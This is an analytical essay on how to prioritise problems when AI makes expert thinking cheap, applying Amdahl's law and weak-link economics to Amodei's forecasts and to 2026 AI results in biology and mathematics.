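# Which problems to solve first when AI makes thinking cheap, and what it costs to compress decades of progress into years

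## What becomes scarce when thinking is cheap

Cognitive labour is work that consists of thinking, such as reading, reasoning, coding, designing and analysing, whether done by a person or a machine. Almost everything a society wants, from vaccines to bridges, takes a good deal of it, and until recently only people could supply it. Experts take decades to train, so universities, companies and governments organised themselves around a shortage of expert hours. Artificial intelligence (AI) is easing that shortage. If the trend holds, cognitive labour will become abundant, meaning that an extra hour of expert-level thinking will cost so little that a lack of it seldom limits a project. Other things will limit projects instead, such as laboratory space, growing seasons, permits, or the electricity and chips that AI runs on. A few ideas from computing, economics and philanthropy help identify those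 limits and decide what to do about them.

### The supply of thinking in late 2026

AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, now finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its own staff work, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, they ran for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher there uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. One found that it has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and the other found a thirteenfold yearly fall. Even if computing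 costs fall only fourfold a year, which is the paper's cautious assumption, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years.

The running-time figures don't measure output, and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge the results. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The price falls apply to a fixed level of ability, while the newest models may need far more computing than the old ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a group that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task, in human expert hours, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks no longer give reliable readings above 16 hours, so the test can no longer measure the best agents well. But the tasks are mostly self-contained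 software work that is easy to score. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is the input or step that sets the pace of a whole process, so that more of anything else helps little. The simplest arithmetic for bottlenecks comes from computer design. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, while the rest runs as slowly as before. Put thinking in the place of the shareable part, and Amdahl's law becomes:

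speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of six years of thinking (reading, design and analysis) and four years of building, measuring and waiting for approval. If thinking becomes twice as fast, the project takes seven years. If it becomes ten times as fast, the project takes about four years and seven months, 87% of which is building, measuring and waiting. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take four years, a speedup of 2.5 times.

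The gains also shrink quickly. The first doubling in speed saves three years, while going from a hundredfold speedup to an infinite one saves about three weeks. These gains are the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done when more or better thinking is added and all else stays fixed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, popularized the phrase in 2024 and listed five factors that limit those returns. OpenAI similarly expects that as it automates its own research, the tasks that are hard to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and set the pace.

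The law treats the four slow years as fixed, but in practice they can shrink or grow. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, describes an imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Teams of agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut the list to forty. The programme picks six to make, but the measuring instrument has time for only two. Good thinking has saved a great deal of physical work, because nobody had to synthesise the other 9,960 candidates to reject them. If it also halved the slow part of the ten-year project, unlimited thinking would bring the total down to two years instead of four. But more thinking can also lengthen the slow part, because every plausible proposal adds to the queue for the instrument, and someone has to sort that queue.

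DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects four things to become scarce in science once reasoning is plentiful: the selection of questions worth pursuing, access to the physical world, the validation of results, and decisions by institutions that can be held accountable for them. DeBardeleben also raises the objection that selection and validation are largely reasoning, so capable agents should make them less scarce too. The reply is that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, and that authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution. This is convincing about measurements but less convincing about selection. Agents can probably take over much of selection, but not the part that depends on the institution's goals.

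How much faster a field can go when AI speeds up only its thinking depends on p, the share of the work that is thinking, which varies enormously between fields. The limit is 1.25 times faster for a field that is 20% thinking and 100 times faster for one that is 99% thinking. In pure mathematics and parts of computer science, p is high because the search for an answer and the decisive check both run inside a computer. This largely explains why mathematics produced so many of the striking AI results of 2026.

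### Weak links

Economists' version of the argument covers a whole economy and lets inputs partly replace one another. Inputs are complements when each is of little use without the others. A bakery with a thousand ovens and no flour, for example, makes no bread. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. At σ = 0, inputs work only in fixed proportions, as in a recipe. At σ = 1 or above, output can grow without limit even if only one input does. Between 0 and 1, every input is essential, and the scarcest ones, which economists call weak links, limit what the others can produce. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 because rubber seals turned brittle in the cold.

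Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if AI made some group of tasks infinitely productive and left all the others as they were. In their model output is a sum over tasks, with the quantity of each task raised to a power that is negative when σ is below one. As the quantity of an automated task goes to infinity, its term goes to zero and drops out of the sum. Output then depends only on the tasks that remain, and their weight can be read off from their present share of income. If a is the share of gross domestic product (GDP) that goes to the automated tasks, output grows by a factor of:

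(1 / (1 − a))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. With σ at one half, infinite software would make the country about 2% richer. For cognitive labour as a whole, Jones and Tonetti start from the two thirds of GDP that goes to workers and suppose that half of this pays for thinking, so that a is one third. The result then depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain in GDP from unlimited cognitive labour |
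|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

Their preferred value of σ is 0.3. Their draft of March 2026, which they label preliminary, gives 18% for that case, but the formula gives 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of a related journal article by Jones, also gives 19%, but for half of all economic inputs. At that share and the same σ, the formula would give 35%. When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/(1 − a), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law.

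Jones and Tonetti base their case for a low σ partly on studies of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly put that elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those estimates as an upper bound on σ. They also point to computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from around 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it that its share rose. Meanwhile, income per person in the United States has kept growing at roughly 2% a year, as it has since 1870.

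That is strong evidence about computers, but it may be weaker evidence about AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. That decision was the weak link, so faster computers only improved a step that was already strong. An AI agent that also makes the decision removes a weak link.

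The 19% is also a static estimate, which leaves out new ideas and whatever the people released from desk work might do elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti add ideas in a second model, in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If AI merely continues the historical pattern, yearly growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 9.6% in 2040 in the March draft, and 13% in the slides of a talk that Jones gave that May. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to another of Jones's talks, predicts at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. These forecasts vary too widely to be much use, but large gains do seem to depend on removing most of the weak links first, however long that takes.

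GDP is also a poor guide to what matters most. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might greatly improve people's lives while adding little to measured output. We need another way to compare problems when deciding which ones AI should work on.

### Ranking problems when prices change

The most common rule comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out where money or effort does the most good. It compares problems on three counts. Scale is how much good a solution would do. Tractability is how far extra effort moves the problem towards a solution. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets already. The careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised a version in which the three are ratios that multiply together:

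- scale = good done / share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Nobody can measure the three ratios precisely, but using them forces people to say which one they disagree about.

Cheap thinking most directly affects tractability, and it makes some problems much more tractable than others. In an invented example, a charity can pay for either a long trial of a dementia drug or a search for security flaws in hospital software. At today's prices, the trial does three times as much good per dollar. Thinking makes up 20% of the trial's cost, with the rest going to nurses, scans and years of follow-up, but it makes up 90% of the cost of the software work. If thinking becomes ten times cheaper, Amdahl's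 formula, with costs in place of time, puts the trial at 82% of its original cost and the software work at 19%. If the benefits of both projects stay the same, the software work then does about 1.4 times as much good per dollar as the trial.

The charity may still do well to keep its money in the trial and use AI agents on the software. If everyone can afford agents that look for flaws, many people will run them, so the problem will no longer be neglected and an extra dollar spent on it will achieve less. The trial is still short of nurses and scanners, which agents cannot provide. Older rankings assumed one pool of resources at one set of prices, but cheap thinking creates at least two pools, which need separate rankings.

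AI can also change the scale of a problem. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms, because damaging a single link can have severe consequences. Someone who misused an AI with superhuman programming skill could break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. On that view, AI makes security work both more important and easier.

### Three separate questions

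People arguing about where to use AI tend to conflate three questions that have different answers. One is which problems should get scarce resources first, and by what rule. This is called priority-setting. DeBardeleben's materials programme faces this question when six samples are ready and there is instrument time for only two.

Speed also involves trade-offs. The programme could buy more instruments and test all six samples at once. This would use more money, electricity and staff, and it would have an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of those resources. The same choice arises on a much larger scale with compression, which means achieving in a few years the progress that would otherwise have taken decades. Compression may have long-term effects that nobody had time to observe, and it may change people's work or surroundings faster than they can adapt.

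The right measurement can settle some disputes, but not a conflict over values, because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what matters. DeBardeleben borrows this point from Alvin Weinberg, who argued in the 1960s that choosing among competent, feasible research projects depends on a system of values. A program that schedules the instrument reflects such values even if nobody wrote them down. In the materials search, one sample would teach the scientists the most and another might serve an urgent mission. An agent can work out what each test is likely to reveal, but someone with authority still has to decide which goal the laboratory should put first.

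## Amodei's list: five areas ranked by benefit to human life

The best-known proposal for what AI should do first is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Amodei, who heads a company that sells AI. He picks out five areas: biology and physical health, neuroscience and mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. He chose them because he thinks they have the greatest potential to improve human life directly. He also expects AI to help robotics, manufacturing and energy, but he left them off the list.

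His forecasts cover the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. It has no body, but it can direct robots and people. When Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay, he thought such a system could be as little as one or two years away, so in his view the forecast period had not yet begun.

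Effective altruists compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Amodei's list is based on scale. He considers tractability later, when he asks how much intelligence would help in each area. Neglectedness is, if anything, a reason to favor other problems. Amodei explains that Anthropic talks more about AI's risks than its benefits because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks depend heavily on what people do. By that reasoning, an extra dollar might do more good in AI safety than in any of the five areas.

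### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei rejects two extreme views. One is that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days. The other is that physical and social limits would leave it with almost nothing to add. He expects the truth to lie somewhere in between, depending on five limits:

| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cell cultures can take days or weeks to grow | Methods that replace slow animal experiments with work on cells |
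| Need for data | Physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them | Building a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The paths of three bodies orbiting one another soon become unpredictable | None in general, since far more computing buys only slightly longer forecasts |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | A better trial system, or jurisdictions with less bureaucracy |
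| Physical laws | Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy | None |

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first. He thinks AI will later find ways around more and more of them, though never around the laws of physics. In terms of Amdahl's law, AI would first speed up the thinking and then start to shorten the steps that faster thinking alone can't speed up.

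Anthropic describes a case in which even the strongest AI agents could not fetch virus sequences from a public database accurately enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the researchers gave the agents a program that retrieves records by fixed rules. Those sequences were already in the database, but when nobody has collected the data, someone has to run an experiment, and the wait for cells to grow is much harder to eliminate.

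### The case for biology

Biology runs into most of these limits at once. Experiments are slow, clean data are scarce, and the chemistry of the human body is extremely complicated. Many biologists have therefore expected AI to help with analysing data and little else. Amodei replies that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments, telling people or robots to run them, and inventing new methods. His argument for a tenfold speedup goes like this:

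1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR.
2. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. This suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.
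3. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool.
4. Many of them, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them in parallel.
5. With far more talented researchers, the rate could therefore rise at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

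Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century". He expects it to include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, the elimination of most cancer, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Amodei offers no count to support "more than half", and his full tenfold gain assumes that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. That assumption is the most doubtful step in his argument. Suppose the big discoveries account for exactly half of progress and only they speed up tenfold. If the two halves simply add together, biology as a whole moves 5.5 times faster, and ten years bring 55 years of progress. But each discovery may have to pass through slower work, such as turning a tool into a treatment, before it helps anyone. If that work takes half the total time and doesn't speed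 up, the overall speedup under Amdahl's law is only 1.8 times, or 18 years of progress in ten.

The evidence that skill is the scarce input is also mixed. People who make several discoveries also tend to have good laboratories, steady funding and talented students. Amodei points out that many successful projects were scrappy or began as afterthoughts, so money can't explain everything. But we rarely hear about the scrappy ones that failed. If a breakthrough takes hundreds of attempts, the number of experiments matters too.

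CRISPR, Amodei's favourite example of a late discovery, is a less clear case than he suggests, because part of the delay was a wait for data. Researchers in Japan noticed CRISPR's odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but biologists did not show until 2007 that the repeats belong to an immune system. An important clue came in 2005, when several groups found that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA. That comparison needed sequence databases that barely existed in 1987. Once the data were there, though, more people looking for patterns might well have found the match sooner.

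Amodei settles on a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because discoveries depend on one another. He thinks experiments and new equipment need a minimum number of rounds that greater intelligence cannot reduce, although many projects can run in parallel. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one.

A more general objection is that intelligence has diminishing returns. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes a version that compares gaining intelligence to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. This objection barely weakens the case for biology, which mainly needs more researchers as good as the best humans, working faster. The same writer accepts that machines will have advantages in speed and memory.

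Even if biology made a century of progress in a decade, some of the predicted benefits would need more than that. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and thinks a cut of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 87% in a century and take 148 years to fall by 95%. The lifespan forecast relies on the rise in life expectancy from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. Much of that rise came from preventing child deaths, and Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing is a different problem.

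### From candidate drug to treatment

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. In a standard trial that compares two averages, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. COVID-19 vaccines received approval in nine months, and Amodei's forecast assumes about a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well.

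Smaller trials aren't always shorter, though. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to wait for some untreated participants to fall ill. Amodei concedes that even if AI did double the human lifespan within five to ten years, we might not know it by then.

Early results from AI-designed drugs show the same split between fast design and slow testing. In 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a mid-stage trial of rentosertib, a treatment for a scarring lung disease. Insilico's AI software had helped find both the biological target and the molecule. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. With only 71 patients in four groups, the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug, then about four more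 years to get these results, and larger trials had yet to be run.

Amodei later gives this stage much more weight. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another essay from 2026, he says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the US or European regulatory process. Whether the biology forecast is possible depends largely on whether the process takes that long or only one year. The forecast allows for "a few tries" at each treatment, and at one year per try, several would fit into five years. At seven or eight years, a drug that entered the process on the day powerful AI arrived would reach patients towards the end of the decade, too late for anyone to learn from it and try again.

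AI could make the wait longer. Amodei warns that without reform, the number of new candidates will "jam or overload" the system. If ten times as many candidates arrived each year but regulators and trial sites could handle no more than they do now, the queue would grow by nine years of work every year.

He therefore wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments. AI might predict whether a drug is toxic, which would make some animal tests unnecessary. It might also choose doses more accurately, or simulate part of the group that doesn't receive the drug, so that a trial needs fewer volunteers. He also suggests using surrogate endpoints, early signs that stand in for the outcome patients care about.

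Alzheimer's disease shows the appeal and the danger of surrogates. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, although the evidence that it slowed patients' decline was weak and contradictory. The manufacturer dropped the drug in 2024. A surrogate saves years only if it predicts the outcome, and establishing that usually takes long trials. This reform may therefore do little to speed up the first treatments for a disease, though it could help later ones a lot.

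Amodei's priorities also change in his two 2026 essays. *The Adolescence of Technology* turns from AI's benefits to its risks, which range from systems that act against human wishes to mass unemployment. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asks for stricter regulation of AI itself, with mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models. In medicine and other fields that AI speeds up, he worries more about regulators holding back progress than about them missing important dangers. His 2024 forecast allowed for delays from clinical trials, but by 2026 he was calling for action on the approval system as soon as possible.

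### 950 agents and one enzyme

According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company formed a biology group in spring 2026 to test whether AI models could speed up the kind of discovery that starts with a scientist noticing something odd in nature. The group had roughly 950 agents running on Claude, the company's AI model, search DNA data for 21 hours. The agents looked at reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them down to 20 for further study.

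In one system that stood out, an agent spotted repeats in the DNA by eye rather than with a specialised program, as described in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). The system, which Anthropic named ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), comes from viruses that infect bacteria, and its layout resembles CRISPR. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The company's technical report describes a search that ran without human intervention, then a second phase in which the scientists directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active and did not know what the system does for the virus.

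Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery wasn't new. Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022, and his team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published its findings. The team had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

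Nobody has published evidence that establishes whether the agents worked independently. If they did, they needed less than a day to notice something that specialists had been studying for years. If information leaked or people steered the search, the result is much weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

Either way, noticing the pattern probably wasn't the slow part, since the Copenhagen team had already noticed it and was still working towards publication. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who reviewed Anthropic's paper, was more positive and called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

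The agents have done roughly what the Japanese researchers did in 1987, when they noticed the strange repeats now called CRISPR without knowing their purpose. If Amodei is right that a shortage of ingenuity caused most of the delay after that, AI should help biologists find out what ART does within months or a few years. As of early October, ART's function was still unknown.

AI has done more in protein design, where a researcher can specify the function in advance. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* covers a project to design binders, small proteins that latch tightly onto a target, as many drugs do. Designing one from scratch has typically taken protein engineers months per target. Claude chose where to bind, ran existing design software and screened the candidates, using up to 12,500 hours of computing on high-end chips in a 48-hour session. Fierce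 Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that a team led by Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR, used an AI design platform to create a new enzyme that binds to DNA and cuts it. These results support the idea that AI can help researchers make tools faster. But a binder that works in a laboratory must still go through the same trials as any other drug candidate.

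### Poverty, governance and the last mile

Amodei applies the biology argument almost unchanged to mental health, then becomes less confident. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace as he expects it to favour health. A disease can't use AI, but both sides in a conflict can, and AI could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that democracies gain a lead in AI and share its benefits with countries that support them. This is a political strategy, and most of its difficulties have little to do with a shortage of thinking. He says he has no clear answers on work and meaning.

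Economic development falls in between. Amodei doubts that AI can fix poverty as reliably as it can invent technologies, because economies are complex and because corruption, weak institutions and public distrust get in the way. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in developing countries, which he thinks would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Ten years at that rate would raise income from $2,000 to about $12,400, close to China's level. Five years would raise it only to about $5,000, and population growth would reduce both figures.

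The order of the list therefore matches Amodei's confidence fairly well. He expects intelligence to help most in the areas near the top, but it is much less clear that these areas matter most to people. Someone who cared only about the scale of each problem might well put poverty or peace first.

Even in health, invention may not be the main obstacle. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because it sees human imperfections and institutional and legal constraints as tighter limits than he does. Amodei, however, argues that drugs are hard to develop but usually reach patients once they exist.

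Doctors have been able to cure most cases of tuberculosis since the 1950s, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year, partly because treatment takes months and many patients never get a diagnosis. Cost can be an obstacle even in rich countries. When the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir reached the US market in 2013, a course cost $84,000, and many state health programmes reserved it for the sickest patients. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits will reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

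Some inventions make delivery easier, however. Amodei's example is malaria, which is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it. A vaccine that works after one dose would remove much of that burden. If AI can produce more candidate drugs than anyone can test, laboratories could favour those that are cheap to make, keep without refrigeration and work in a single dose. Such a drug could save more lives than a slightly more effective one that needs a specialist hospital.

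## Mathematics in 2026: the first field where thinking became plentiful

Mathematicians can state a problem, search for a proof and check the result entirely on a computer, without the wait for patients that slows drug development. When AI agents do all three, they can use each failed attempt to improve the next one immediately, without running an experiment first. Mathematics in 2026 therefore offers the best evidence so far of which problems get solved first when thinking is plentiful and little else limits progress.

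### Problems with an instant check

Problems are easiest to automate when a short program can score every attempt. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, repeatedly rewrites computer programs and builds on the versions that score best. DeBardeleben cites AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

The degree-diameter problem has an equally simple check. It asks how many points a network can have if no point has more than a given number of links (the degree) and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart (the diameter). To check a candidate, a program only has to count points, links and steps. A shared public table lists the largest known network for each of 126 combinations of degree and diameter. Its log shows that 192 records were replaced in 2026, up to 7 October, across 80 of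 those combinations. Only the first replacement for each combination beat a record from before 2026, so the other 112 beat records set earlier that year.

The table can't show that AI caused the burst. The timing fits, but DeBardeleben warns that the log is incomplete for earlier years, so better reporting may explain part of the rise. The count also gives the same weight to a network one point larger than the old record as to one twice as large. A record is only the largest network anyone has found. Showing that no larger one exists requires a proof about every possible network, which a program can't check by counting.

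### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them. In February 2026 OpenAI tried its model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) noted that the proofs were hard to verify without expert review. Within months, much of that checking had moved to Lean, a programming language for proofs.

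In Lean, the author writes both the statement and the proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results that have already passed. For example, a proof that two even numbers add up to an even number starts from the definition, which says the numbers are 2m and 2n for some whole numbers m and n. The proof then rewrites their sum as 2(m + n), which Lean accepts only because a rule of arithmetic allows it. If the author skips a step that Lean can't fill in, the proof fails.

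Writing proofs this way was so tedious that few people did it. That changed in summer 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics. In early September Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of code in 11 days. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. A startup called Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages and that no one person had fully understood. Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers.

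Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. If someone leaves out a condition by mistake, Lean may certify a valid proof of something trivial. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, describes the certificate as moving trust from the AI model to Lean's kernel, while a person still has to read the formal statement. Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof.

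Lean also widened the range of problems suitable for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, built a test from open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A problem qualifies if someone can state it in Lean. The AI then has to prove either the statement or its negation. Epoch's researchers also tried to pick mathematically interesting problems, but they gave priority to problems whose solutions could be checked.

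AI had already produced its first historically significant proof in May, on an Erdős problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not targeted this one in particular.

### How OpenAI came to Navier–Stokes

OpenAI chose its September targets more deliberately. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Since the 1930s mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed would grow without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

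OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the company allocated its agents:

1. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had fallen. They set an internal model to work on all the open ones, along with a few other important problems and some easier ones.
2. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, solved one of the easier problems. They showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force.
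3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. They had different groups of agents try different approaches, then collected the best ideas and passed them between groups.
5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof. Formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

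The agents did the mathematics, but people chose the problems, noticed the breakthrough and redirected the effort. Researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The agents wrote 300 billion tokens (small chunks of text) in total. The Navier–Stokes work used 130 billion of them and cost millions of dollars in computing. The other 170 billion went to the remaining problems and produced no other Millennium solution.

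The rumours turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. In August they had used AI to prove blow-up for the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster suspects that news of their approach steered OpenAI towards the same method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

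Many experts also objected that OpenAI had solved the wrong version of the problem. Its proof needs a carefully designed external force on the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording allows such a force, but most specialists leave it out when they state the problem, as Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains.

OpenAI's result has held up well since then. On 27 November, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), by two mathematicians at Fudan University, gave a self-contained proof. Lei and Ren also showed that if the fluid starts in motion, the force can be as small as one likes, though not zero. A week earlier, Alpöge and Buckmaster had posted a 79-page proof of blow-up with no force at all, again with a great deal of help from AI. Lean has checked that proof only on the assumption that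 a certain numerical solution exists. Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the calculation behind that solution when *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) described their work the day after they posted it. Outsiders can't complete the check without that calculation. The prize is at least two years off, because the Clay Institute requires publication followed by two years of general acceptance. OpenAI does not intend to claim it.

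### Four thousand problems

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, after posing about 4,000 open problems to an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

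Many of the model's 372 solutions are only partial, so the share of the 4,000 open problems it fully solved is lower than 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of full solutions at 63%, with special cases making up another 27%. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, gives a rate of 6%. Any such rate depends on how hard the problems were, so the paper's comparison of the October figure with the 45% rate OpenAI had announced earlier means little unless both lists were equally difficult.

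The three-hour average per result leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. If every failed attempt took as long as a successful one, the 4,000 problems would have used about 32 hours of computing per result. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed the same omission in August, when OpenAI announced ten solutions at under $2,000 each without mentioning how many attempts had failed.

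Not every result was correct on release. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Lean had checked about 42% of the collection, but that figure divides 300 results by 719 manuscripts, and one family can include several manuscripts. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

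The collection is still an extraordinary achievement. One paper settled a famous question by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Another, from October, made the first real advance in decades on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. Those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The conjecture is that all the relevant zeros have a real part of 1/2, and the paper proved that none has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI notes that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours.

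### Riemann and 3-SAT

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and the Lean community certified it the next day. OpenAI's agents had tried the problem in September without success. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof involved much more human guidance than most of the October results.

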